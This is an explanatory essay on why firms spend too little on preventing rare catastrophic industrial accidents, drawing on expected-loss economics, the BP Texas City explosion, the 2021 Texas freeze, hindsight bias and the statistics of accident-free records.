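# Why firms underinvest in preventing rare catastrophic accidents

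## What does it mean to underinvest in preventing a rare accident?

A catastrophic accident is one that is unlikely in any given year but causes a loss large enough to threaten the firm that causes it, or many people outside the firm. These accidents usually happen at refineries, chemical plants, offshore platforms and nuclear power stations. A toxic release from a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people in 1984, and an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 in 1988. Economists and safety specialists often say that firms in such industries spend too little on preventing these accidents. Some of their explanations are about what managers believe, some about what people at a plant get used to, and some about who pays. The same explanations may apply to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose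 AI models, if those models could do harm on a comparable scale.

A firm underinvests in preventing a rare accident when it spends less than the expected harm avoided would justify. Applying this standard requires deciding how to calculate expected harm and whose harm to count.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from an accident is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a person with a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000. The expected loss is $10,000, the average amount the person would pay if they faced the same risk many times.

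Prevention costs money too, so the aim is to minimize the cost of prevention plus the remaining expected harm. Shavell works through an accident that would do harm of 100. With no care, its probability is 15 percent. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent. The totals are 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best. High care is still better than no care, but moving from moderate to high care costs 3 and avoids only 2 in expected harm. Prevention is therefore worth buying until the last dollar spent avoids one dollar of expected harm. If a firm spends x on prevention, the probability of an accident is p(x), and the harm is h, then the best x minimizes x + p(x)h. Where spending can vary smoothly, that is the point at which −p′(x)h = 1.

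American courts have had a rougher version since the 1940s. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke away from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its load of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody knew it was leaking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) wrote that an owner's liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the injury it would cause (L), or B < PL. He did not assign numbers to these terms, and held only that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

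### A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance

A plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cause $10 billion of harm has an expected loss of $10 million a year. A safety measure that halved this chance would avoid $5 million of expected harm a year. If the measure cost $3 million a year, it would be worth buying, because it would produce a net benefit of $2 million a year.

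Suppose an engineer proposes another measure, also at $3 million a year, that would halve the chance again. It would avoid $2.5 million of expected harm a year, which is less than it costs, so by the expected-loss rule the firm should turn it down. A firm that follows the rule therefore still runs a 1-in-2,000 chance every year of a $10 billion accident. If the accident happens, that alone does not show that the firm underinvested. To judge that, one has to know what measures were available, what they cost and how much they would have reduced the chance.

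A safety measure must often be paid for upfront, while its benefits are spread over decades. In *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, Kunreuther and Heal (2012) say a firm should then compare the cost with the sum of the discounted expected benefits for each year the measure will last. The result depends heavily on the discount rate. An expected benefit of $5 million a year for 25 years is worth about $104 million today at a rate of 1.5 percent and about $32 million at 15 percent. A $60 million safety system is therefore worth buying at the lower rate but not at the higher one, even though the estimated risk is the same.

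The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* used by inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) includes such a calculation for a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, about £1.3 million for each death avoided, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. The sum is so small because the probability is low. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the sum would be ten times larger. HSE warns that the inputs for major accidents are uncertain, because someone has to estimate how often such accidents happen and how bad they would be.

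HSE also expects firms to spend beyond break-even. A firm may refuse a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so spending up to about £93,000 might be reasonable for this plant. Some such margin is arguably justified because many people are risk-averse. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $10 million, but plenty of people would pay more than $10 million to eliminate that risk. Shavell similarly argues that, in liability, a gamble deters a risk-averse party more than a certain payment of the same expected value. A standard based on expected loss alone is therefore, if anything, lenient on firms.

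### Two ways of turning the measure down

If the plant's managers believe that the chance of the accident is 1 in 5,000, they will put the expected loss at $2 million a year and the gain from halving it at $1 million, so they will decline the $3 million measure. If the firm would have to pay for all the harm, this is a mistake against its own interest. It saves $3 million a year but takes on $5 million a year of expected loss, which leaves its owners $2 million a year worse off on average.

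Now suppose the managers estimate the chance correctly, but the firm would pay only $2 billion of the $10 billion. It might have only $2 billion in assets, and Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party treats liability beyond its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. The firm's own expected loss is again $2 million a year, and the gain from halving it is again $1 million. This firm also declines the measure, and its arithmetic is correct, since declining leaves its owners $2 million a year better off. Workers, neighbors and taxpayers bear $4 million a year of expected harm that the measure would have prevented.

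| Chance the managers believe | Harm the firm would pay for | Yearly gain they see | Do they pay $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| 1 in 5,000 | $10 billion | $1 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | $1 million | No |
| 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion | $0.2 million | No |

A firm underinvests privately when it spends less on prevention than its own expected losses would justify, and socially when it spends less than everyone's expected losses would justify. The firm with the wrong probability does both. The firm with the $2 billion exposure underinvests only socially, so its shareholders have no reason to complain.

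Liability law can bring the two standards together. In Shavell's example, an injurer who faces no liability spends nothing on care, and total costs come to 15 when they could have been 13. An injurer who must pay for every loss minimizes the same total as society would, and so chooses moderate care. HSE addresses the gap by telling firms that the benefits of a measure must include reduced risk to the public and the wider community as well as to workers. It does not require firms to consider their reputation or share price, though it notes that these often strongly influence the decision to invest.

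Kunreuther and Heal make much the same distinction. They list ways in which people misjudge rare risks, such as ignoring a probability once it seems small enough, and separately discuss cases in which not investing is "economically rational". One of their examples is a power company on a shared grid. When an Ohio utility failed in August 2003, other utilities and their customers across the northeastern United States and southeastern Canada bore part of the cost. If a company in that position pays to trim the trees along its lines, it gets only some of the benefit.

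The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the managers who believe the chance is 1 in 5,000 see a convincing estimate of 1 in 1,000, they will buy the measure out of self-interest. Any estimate above about 1 in 1,700 would be enough. The same estimate won't change the decision of the firm with $2 billion at stake, because its managers already accept it. That firm will buy the measure only if it stands to pay more than $6 billion of the harm or if a regulator orders it to. Better information could even make this firm less safe. If its managers had wrongly believed the chance was 1 in 300, they would have seen a gain of $3.3 million and bought the measure, and an accurate estimate would lead them to drop it.

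In the last row of the table, correcting the managers' belief raises the gain they see from $0.2 million to $1 million, still well short of $3 million. Making the firm pay for all the harm without correcting the belief also raises the gain to $1 million. Either reform alone would seem to have failed at such a firm, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the firm did not have the problem the reform addressed.

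The three firms that refuse are hard to tell apart from outside, because they all do the same thing. Distinguishing them would require evidence of how likely the managers thought an accident was and how much of the harm they expected the firm to pay for.

### Frequent accidents and rare ones

The same arithmetic applies to frequent accidents. Suppose the plant also has 200 minor injuries a year, costing $50,000 each. That is $10 million a year, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe, so a program that halves the injuries is worth as much as a measure that halves the chance of the explosion. In practice the two are very different to manage. The injuries turn up every year in medical bills and lost shifts, and if the program works, the manager can see most of the $5 million in savings within a year or two. The catastrophe costs nothing in nearly every year. About 97 out of 100 plants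 like this one would run for 25 years without it, even if they never adopted the safety measure.

Safety specialists call the two jobs occupational safety and process safety. Occupational safety deals with falls, vehicle collisions and other injuries to individual workers. Process safety deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases from an industrial process. According to the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Managing Process Safety* (2025), process safety usually involves higher levels of energy, and its incidents are less common and more likely to be severe. It also focuses on the safety of the system, while occupational safety focuses on the people who interact with the system. The accidents on the institute's partial list of process accidents since 1974 killed more than 5,500 people, over 3,000 of them at Bhopal. Because a single accident can kill more people than decades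 of others, the average death toll over a period without one is a poor guide to the risk.

A good record on one is therefore weak evidence of a good record on the other. The safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, whom the institute quotes, gives the example of an airline. Its lost-time injuries (those that keep an employee off work) come largely from baggage handling and stress, and no passenger would use their rate to judge how likely the plane is to crash.

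In March 2005 an explosion at the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal body that investigated, found that BP's management had continued to believe that personal injury rates reflected total safety performance. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), senior executives considered intervening further at the refinery but did not, because the injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery sent supervisors a summary that described safety performance so far that year as possibly "the best ever". An independent panel credited BP with significant improvements in injury rates but said that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" them as a sign of acceptable process safety, CBS News reported.

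BP really did reduce injuries. Its record shows that a firm can get better at preventing frequent accidents while a rare one becomes more likely, so a low injury rate does not rule out underinvestment in preventing rare accidents. One company's record cannot show, however, that firms in general neglect process safety.

### Five explanations

Five explanations for underinvestment come up again and again in writing on the subject.

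- Absence of feedback is the lack of any observable result that tells a firm whether its spending on prevention is working, and it concerns beliefs.
- Disaster myopia, a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of a rare shock that grows as time passes without one, also concerns beliefs.
- Normalization of deviance concerns habits: people in an organization gradually accept as normal the signs or practices that its own standards once treated as unacceptable.
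- Short managerial tenure concerns incentives, because a manager who will soon move on bears the cost of prevention now and may be gone before an accident happens.
- Limited liability, the rule that owners lose no more than they have put into the firm, concerns incentives as well, since it leaves part of the harm to other people.

These causes affect different parts of the plant's calculation. Absence of feedback and disaster myopia affect managers' estimate of the 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. Limited liability affects how much of the $10 billion loss the owners count. Short tenure can reduce the manager's expected gain from prevention even when both figures are unchanged, because the manager counts only the years before the next posting. This is an unusual incentive problem, since the manager may calculate correctly and the firm's own shareholders lose as a result.

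Normalization of deviance is harder to classify because it can act in two ways. It can distort the estimate of the chance of an accident, if staff come to read a warning sign as harmless, and it can also undo a measure the firm has already bought. The budget would not reveal the second kind of underinvestment, since the firm may go on paying its $3 million a year while operators get used to running the plant with a broken alarm, and the measure no longer halves the risk.

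## Do firms in fact spend too little?

Some accidents happen to firms that spend the right amount on prevention. If 2,000 plants follow the expected-loss rule, and each therefore has a 1-in-2,000 chance of the $10 billion accident each year, an average of one plant a year will have it.

An accident is still some evidence of underinvestment. If only half the plants in an industry bought the worthwhile $3 million measure, the plants without it run twice the risk and so have two-thirds of the accidents. An outsider who cannot tell the plants apart should think it 50 percent likely that any given plant skipped the measure, and about 67 percent likely once that plant has had an accident. Twenty-five years without an accident should lower the estimate only from 50 percent to 49.7. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have failed to consider systematically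 what an outcome can reveal about how likely it was beforehand.

People tend to judge a precaution more necessary once they know the accident happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about whether the city of Duluth should pay an operator through the winter to raise a drawbridge if the river threatened to flood. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before the decision, and others as a trial after the city had declined, the river had flooded in the bridge's first winter and a bakery had sued. Both groups had to use a threshold probability of flooding derived from Learned Hand's formula. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that only 24 percent of the first group would have hired the operator, while 56.9 percent of those who knew about the flood thought the city should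 have. In one version of the trial, the judge warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine other outcomes, but this made no significant difference.

Part of that gap may be reasonable, since a flood in the first winter is evidence that floods are more likely than the city had assumed. But negligence depends on what the city should have known beforehand, and most of the students who weren't told about the flood sided with the city. People who read an accident report that names the one missing valve or alarm are in the same position as the students who were told.

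### When nobody knows the probability

Underspending is even harder to show when the chance of an accident is unknown. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, argued that banks had taken on too much exposure to rare shocks, such as a foreign country's default. They called exposure excessive when it rested on an underestimate of the shock's probability, but conceded that nobody can demonstrate such excess, before or after the shock, if the probability is unknown.

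Their reason is that people have only two good ways to learn a probability. One is to use a long record from stable conditions. If a plain floods once in 25 years, several centuries of records will give a good estimate, provided the climate and terrain have not changed. The other is to understand the mechanism, as with a fair coin. Neither works for bank shocks, because the economy may have changed by the time the next one arrives.

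Guttentag and Herring argued that observers can infer from symptoms that a bank has neglected a shock, much as doctors recognized many diseases before they had a definitive test. A bank that has no information about its exposure, for example, has probably given the shock no thought. They considered such judgments valid but inconclusive.

Accident investigators work in much the same way, as they did at Texas City and Fukushima. They can find the memo in which a manager refused a measure and the reason the manager gave, but they can't find how many other plants refused the same measure and never had an accident, because nobody investigates those. Another approach is to compare firms before and after a change in how much harm they must pay for, as researchers have done with Texas drillers and with parent companies. If firms become safer when owners have more to lose, incentives matter, but the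 earlier level of safety may or may not have been too low. Judging the level itself requires comparing the price of a measure with the losses it would prevent. That works best for a hazard like the flood plain's, with a long record and precautions that have known prices. Cold weather in Texas comes fairly close to meeting those conditions.

### The Texas freeze

In February 2021 a long spell of extreme cold drove up demand for electricity in Texas while power plants, wind turbines and gas wells froze. The grid operator, ERCOT, had to order blackouts, and some of these cut power to the wells and compressors that supplied gas to the power plants. Nearly 4 million customers, or more than 11 million people, lost power, and at least 111 people died.

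In *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, Golding, Kumar and Mertens, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated what it would have been worth paying to avoid this. Customers went without an average of almost 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or nearly a million megawatt-hours. The economists valued each megawatt-hour at $6,733 for firms, based on the output they produce with it, and at $117.60 for households, for a total of $4.3 billion. Temperatures that low reach Texas about once a decade, so they concluded that preventive measures costing up to $430 million a year were justified.

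| | Total | Per year | Who pays or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winterizing new oil and gas wells | $20,000–50,000 per well | $85–200 million | Oil and gas producers |
| Winterizing 162 gas-fired plants | Up to $95 million | One-time cost | Plant owners |
| Power not delivered | $4.3 billion | $430 million | Electricity customers |
| All losses from the freeze and outage | $80–130 billion | $8–13 billion | Households, businesses and insurers |

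Even at the top of both ranges, the measures for wells and plants would cost $295 million in the first year and $200 million a year after that. They would therefore pay for themselves if they prevented about two-thirds of the lost power in the first year and about half of it in later years. The spending is harder to justify for wind turbines, because blades with built-in heating cost $400,000 per turbine and owners cannot add them to existing turbines. Better coatings and lubricants are cheaper.

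The $4.3 billion is a narrow measure of the harm. It is based on a value of about 12 cents a kilowatt-hour for household electricity, so a freezing night without heat counts for little more than the price of the power. It excludes the deaths, the damaged homes and the contaminated water. The wider estimate of $80 billion to $130 billion is rough and includes damage that the cold would have done anyway. But it is so much larger than the cost of winterizing that preventing even a small share of that damage would have justified the expense.

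The once-a-decade figure overstates the average loss, however, because most cold spells in Texas are milder than the one in 2021. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (Gruber, Gauster and colleagues, 2021) simulated how the current grid would have coped with the weather since 1950 and found nine severe shortages in 71 years, of which 2021 was the largest. Together they came to about 4.4 times the 2021 shortage. At the Dallas economists' prices, this lowers the average loss from $430 million a year to about $270 million, which is slightly less than the highest first-year cost of winterizing. If lost output were the only harm, the case for winterizing would be good but not overwhelming.

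Gruber and colleagues made their own comparison, assuming higher costs. They put the cost of winterizing gas wells and gas plants at about $450 million per gigawatt of capacity and valued lost power at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the legal maximum price in the Texas market. Under these assumptions, winterizing was worthwhile for the first 13 of the about 20 gigawatts of gas capacity that failed. Winterizing coal and wind capacity cost less and was worthwhile for all of it.

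They also reran the comparison without the 2021 freeze in the data. The benefit of winterizing everything over 30 years fell from $11.7 billion to $9.2 billion, and the amount of gas capacity worth winterizing fell by only 4 gigawatts. This is a direct but incomplete answer to the charge of hindsight, because the model still assumes that gas plants start to fail at the temperature at which they failed in 2021. If the plants could have withstood another 3°C of cold, as an owner in 2020 might have expected, the simulated losses would have been less than a third as large. But owners had seen a similar freeze and outage in 2011. Federal investigators had then estimated the cost of winterizing equipment for gas plants, and Texas had passed no law requiring it.

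Texas energy firms very probably spent less on winterizing than was best for society. Whether they also spent less than was best for their own profits is harder to say. During the freeze the price of power hit the maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, at which a 500-megawatt plant that kept running could earn $4.5 million an hour. The federal estimate of the cost of winterizing a gas plant was at most $500,000. On those figures, owners seem to have passed up an excellent investment, but several things could have reduced the return. A winterized plant still needs gas, and its owner cannot winterize someone else's wells. Owners who had already sold their power at a fixed price would not have received the $9,000. The reward also shrinks as more plants winterize, since prices reach the maximum only when power is short. Finally, the payoff is uncertain, since no shortage occurred in 1.7 percent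 of the 30-year periods that Gruber and colleagues simulated.

Competition made it harder for any one owner to winterize first. Quartz pointed out that customers ultimately pay for winterizing, but a firm that does it alone must still match its rivals' prices. According to another Dallas Fed article, firms neglected rare cold because they competed on price and were not required to winterize.

Texas approved mandatory standards in May 2021. *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events* (Golding, 2023) reported that the grid avoided blackouts during a milder cold spell at Christmas 2022, but that 10,000 megawatts of coal, gas and other thermal capacity were offline and gas production fell by almost 20 percent. Golding blamed limited resources and self-policing for hindering inspections.

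Earthquake protection raises the same question of who benefits. *Mitigation Saves*, a report from the National Institute of Building Sciences, estimates that Americans could efficiently spend over $500 billion on strengthening homes against natural hazards and save more than $2 trillion. But in its analysis of federal earthquake grants, avoided property damage alone did not cover the cost of the projects, and the benefits exceeded the cost only when analysts also counted avoided deaths and injuries. An owner who considers only damage to the building may therefore be right to decline such a project.

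### Evidence about people and arguments about firms

If firms also misjudge their own interests, the evidence should show managers getting rare risks wrong. Kunreuther and Heal review much research on such mistakes, but most of it concerns individuals. In one study, many renters would pay no more for a dead-bolt lock if their lease ran for five years instead of one. In another, only 22 percent of subjects asked for information about probabilities before making a risky managerial decision. In laboratory experiments, many people offered nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, apparently because they treated its probability as zero.

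The review's best example of firms making this mistake comes from insurance. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, most American commercial policies kept covering terrorism without charging for it. Insurers and reinsurers then paid more than $35 billion in claims after September 11, 2001. The case is striking because these companies' business was pricing unlikely losses. But it is a single case, and people remember it because the loss happened.

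Kunreuther and Heal argue mostly from incentives when they discuss firms in hazardous industries. An airline gains less from screening its own passengers' bags if it accepts unscreened bags from other airlines. In 1988 terrorists checked a bomb in Malta, and it passed through two more airports before it destroyed Pan Am flight 103. A small chemical firm may ignore safety rules if it expects few inspections and low fines. Both arguments plausibly explain why a well-informed firm might spend too little, but they aren't evidence of how many firms do.

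The research on individuals may carry over to firms, since people run them. But a refinery also has engineers and insurers whose job is to notice risks that a renter overlooks. Experiments with students and consumers cannot show how much difference that makes.

### Measures that cost too much

Some precautions cost far more than they seem to be worth. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected estimates for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to controls on toxic emissions, and calculated what each cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost. Many toxin controls cost tens of millions of dollars per year of life saved, and limiting chloroform from paper mills cost $99 billion.

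Firms mostly had not chosen to spend such sums, so the estimates do little to undermine the claim that they neglect unlikely harms. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, traced the estimates back to the original studies. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls, and regulators had never implemented any of the nine. Nobody had even proposed the chloroform rule. A follow-up study covered 90 environmental measures, of which the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 into effect.

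Tengs replied that firms might have adopted some measures without a rule, and that the experts she interviewed had said so. Heinzerling thought this highly unlikely at such prices, because a firm that cuts pollution gets few of the benefits. She was not neutral, since she had testified against appointing one of the researchers to a senior regulatory post. But her point about incentives is standard economics, and Tengs and her colleagues had not published data on voluntary adoption that would refute it.

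The extreme figures therefore describe mostly rules that regulators considered and did not adopt. They also concern cancers scattered across a population, which are a different problem from a single explosion. They do show that regulators can demand too much spending on unlikely harms. They also give reason for caution about cost comparisons in general, including the Texas one, because estimates for the same measure can differ widely. For the same control on arsenic from glass plants, one estimate was $2.3 million per year of life saved and another was $51 million.

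### Is the shortfall systematic?

Underinvestment is systematic if firms repeatedly spend too little for the same reason. Social underinvestment can fairly be called systematic among firms that can leave much of the harm to others and face no effective rule requiring them to spend more, because they have an incentive to spend too little. The Texas freeze is a well-documented example in which the hazard was foreseeable. The case for calling private underinvestment systematic is much weaker. Firms may plausibly misjudge risks to their own owners, but the evidence comes largely from experiments with individuals and from cases that came to light through a disaster.

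Neither version covers all firms or all hazards. To show that firms in general spend too little, researchers would need a sample of plants chosen before anyone knew which would have accidents. They would also need to know which safety measures each plant had turned down and what those measures would have cost, and they would need a sound estimate of the risk. None of these studies has such a sample, and it may be impossible to estimate the risk soundly for a hazard without a long record.

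## What can a firm learn from accidents that do not happen?

Managers know their own plant's safety record best, but it usually contains no catastrophic accidents. The chance of going 50 years without an accident is 95 percent at a plant where the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, and still 61 percent at a plant where it is 1 in 100. Fifty years without an accident would therefore be unsurprising at either plant, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other.

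### What fifty quiet years are worth

If a firm has had no accidents, dividing accidents by years gives an estimated risk of zero, which nobody should believe. Surgeons have the same problem with an operation that has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three, a formula that Hanley had published in 1983. If an event has not happened in n trials, and n is more than 30, one can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most 3/n per trial.

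The rule comes from finding how high the yearly chance of an accident, p, could be before a clean record would be surprising. The probability of n years without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So 50 years without an accident rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 6 percent. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the plant would have to run for about 3,000 years without an accident.

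The 6 percent is an upper bound, and a firm that used it as an estimate would spend far too much on prevention. With $10 billion at stake, it would put its expected loss at $600 million a year and pay up to $300 million a year to halve the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can cause this kind of error when people use them in later decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds.

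A candid estimate of the risk starts from what one already believes and adjusts it for the years without an accident. Suppose an engineer thinks the yearly chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The expected yearly chance is the average of the two, 0.55 percent. After 50 years without an accident, the engineer should weight each possibility by the probability it gave to that record, which is 0.605 for the higher chance and 0.951 for the lower. The higher chance now has 39 percent of the total weight, and the expected yearly chance falls to 0.39 × 1 percent plus 0.61 × 0.1 percent, or about 0.45 percent.

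Half a century without an accident has therefore lowered the estimate by less than a fifth. The expected loss has fallen from $55 million to $45 million a year, and a $3 million measure that halves the risk is still worth more than seven times its cost. A single accident in the first year would have changed the estimate much more, raising it to 0.92 percent, because an accident is ten times as likely at the more dangerous plant.

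With so little evidence, a firm's estimate of the risk depends heavily on its starting belief. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible chance of an event as equally likely. After n trials without the event, it puts the chance of one on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that this typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. The rule would have given London's Gherkin tower a 50 percent chance of collapsing in its first year. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* adds that a stretch of time does not come divided into trials. Counting the tower's first year as 12 monthly trials instead of one would raise its chance of collapse from 50 percent to 92 percent.

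| Way of estimating | Yearly chance after 50 quiet years | Expected yearly loss, with $10 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents divided by years | 0 | $0 |
| Even odds at the start on 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.45% | $45 million |
| Laplace's rule | 1.9% | $190 million |
| Rule of three, misused as an estimate | 6% | $600 million |

An accident-free record is even less useful for judging whether a preventive measure works. Consider a plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year, where a manager thinks it equally likely that a measure has halved the risk or had no effect. After 50 years without an accident, the manager should be only 50.6 percent sure that it halved the risk.

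A lack of feedback doesn't explain why firms would spend too little on prevention. A firm without feedback could just as easily spend too much, since it would have no evidence that an expensive measure was useless. Something else must cause the underspending, and the obvious candidate is competition for money and time inside the firm, where the costs of prevention are easy to see.

### How maintenance loses to production

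Repenning and Sterman (2001) modeled that competition in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They studied maintenance and process improvement rather than catastrophic accidents, and drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors.

In their model, output depends on how many hours people spend on production and on the capability of the process, meaning how much usable output each hour yields. Capability builds up slowly as people spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects, and it declines as machines wear and procedures go out of date. When output falls short of what senior managers want, they can respond in two ways. They can press people to work longer and faster (the Work Harder loop), which raises output and closes the gap at once. Or they can put time into maintenance and improvement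 (the Work Smarter loop), which also closes the gap, but only after a delay. The delay is a few months for simple machinery and can be several years for something as complex as product development.

Most firms have few spare hours, so the two responses compete. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, they can find more time only by cutting maintenance. This is the Shortcuts loop, and it works well at first because skipping a pump's inspection does not make the pump fail that day. Output rises while capability stays the same. Then capability falls, output falls with it, and managers respond with more pressure, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the Reinvestment loop. It can also run the other way, with better equipment freeing time for further improvement, but in most of the organizations they studied, it caused capability to decline.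 They call the result the capability trap.

Managers draw the wrong conclusions from what they observe. Suppose a team needs six more hours of work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting maintenance and training. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that the staff had been slacking. Only two of those hours were extra work, so the manager overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. Staff have reasons to hide what they cut. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Firms also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects, so senior management eventually consists largely of people who rose that way.

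The best evidence comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it was spending 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, while its plants were running 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Repeated cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, and mechanics were spending their time on breakdowns. A team built a game that simulated several years of a plant's decline or recovery in a few hours, and about 1,200 people had played it by the end of 1992. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that adopted the program and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that didn't.

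BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same program in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months. Later the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by a factor of four. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The job took two weeks and cost $5,000, and members of the team had known how to do it for eight years.

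These are success stories, and the figures for Lima come largely from presentations by people involved in the program. Du Pont's comparison is stronger, though the plants that adopted the program early may already have been better run. Both firms were still clearly losing their own money, so the cases are some of the better evidence that firms spend less on prevention than would serve their own interests. However, they only cover the prevention of breakdowns.

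The argument is in one way stronger for catastrophes. Lima had more than 640 pump failures in 1991, so neglect eventually showed up in its costs. A plant that stops testing its emergency shutdown system also gains production time, but in nearly every year nothing bad happens, so the neglect can get worse without anyone noticing. On the other hand, some of the work that keeps a refinery running also keeps flammable material inside the pipes, so a plant that maintains its pumps to protect output also gets some protection against explosions at no extra cost. The neglect should be worst for alarms, relief systems and other equipment that contributes nothing to output.

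### Counting injuries instead

A firm can judge its safety by a measure that changes over time, and most hazardous plants already have one in their injury rate. But a low injury rate is weak evidence about the risk of explosions, and Hopkins and Maslen argue in *Risky Rewards* that concentrating on it can make a firm complacent about them. A firm trying to lower its injury rate will work on whatever causes injuries each year, such as vehicles, ladders and tripping hazards. Explosions add nothing to the rate in almost every year, so the harder the firm tries to lower it, the more easily it can neglect them, as BP did before the Texas City explosion.

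Paying people for low injury rates also makes those rates less reliable. Hopkins and Maslen describe firms in which staff are under pressure not to report injuries, and others in which managers classify injuries so that they don't affect the bonus. Their book examines bonus schemes at 11 companies in oil, gas, petrochemicals and mining. They chose the companies to cover a range of arrangements, so the study can illustrate these problems but can't show how common they are.

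Many companies have since begun to base bonuses partly on measures of process safety. In 2012, safety determined 30 percent of the annual bonus of BP's top executives, the highest share Hopkins and Maslen had seen. The safety measures included leaks and spills as well as injuries.

### Deaths that probably won't happen

The contrast between injuries and explosions is an instance of a more general claim in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017). A statistical life is a life at risk when nobody knows whose it will be. Statistical lives are predictable if one can say fairly accurately how many people will die, and unpredictable if most likely nobody will die but there is a small chance that some will.

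Suppose a company could save an average of ten lives a year in either of two ways. It could cut road deaths among its drivers from 20 a year to 10, or it could halve a 1-in-500 yearly chance of a gas release that would kill 10,000 people in the next town. The road program would show results within a year or two. The work on the gas release would most likely save nobody for decades. Lipsitch and colleagues argue that people usually take more care to protect the drivers, and that there is no ethical reason for this.

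One proposed explanation is that common ways of estimating low probabilities tend to make them too low. This is true of most estimates based on a plant's own record. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident each year, and the managers of each plant estimate its risk from its own past 50 years. About 951 plants will have had no accident, so their managers will estimate the risk as zero. About 48 will have had one accident, so their managers will estimate it as 1 in 50, which is 20 times too high. The average estimate across all the plants is right, but 95 percent of the estimates are too low, and extra spending at the 48 plants doesn't protect people who live near the others.

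It is doubtful that people generally underestimate the likelihood of rare events. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports experiments in which people estimated how often various causes of death occur. They tended to overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. A recent review, *High impact low probability events*, reports that people often neglect unlikely events beforehand because they do not know of them or never consider them, and often overestimate the risk after a catastrophe. These findings may be compatible, because the researchers told people which causes of death to judge, whereas at a plant that has never had an explosion, perhaps nobody asks how likely one is.

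Lipsitch and colleagues also argue that some decision-makers have rational incentives to treat an unlikely risk as even less likely than it is. A firm with limited liability, for example, would not pay for all the harm an accident caused. Competition could create a similar incentive, because a company that neglects the gas release will probably look more efficient than its rivals over any period in which they are compared.

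Airlines do not fit the theory well. Nobody can identify in advance which passengers will die in a crash, so they are statistical lives, yet airlines take the risk of a crash very seriously and manage it separately from injuries to staff. Hopkins and Maslen attribute this to how much an airline stands to lose. A crash can kill hundreds of customers, some of them influential or with influential relatives, and a boycott could put the company out of business. If they are right, a lack of feedback does not necessarily lead a firm to underinvest when the penalty for an accident is large and its managers know it.

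Deaths that one firm cannot predict can be predictable for a whole society. A country with 1,000 plants like those above should expect about one catastrophic accident a year, and its government can plan for that even though most plant managers will never see one. Lipsitch and colleagues therefore call the underprotection a market failure and suggest correcting it with regulation or compulsory liability insurance.

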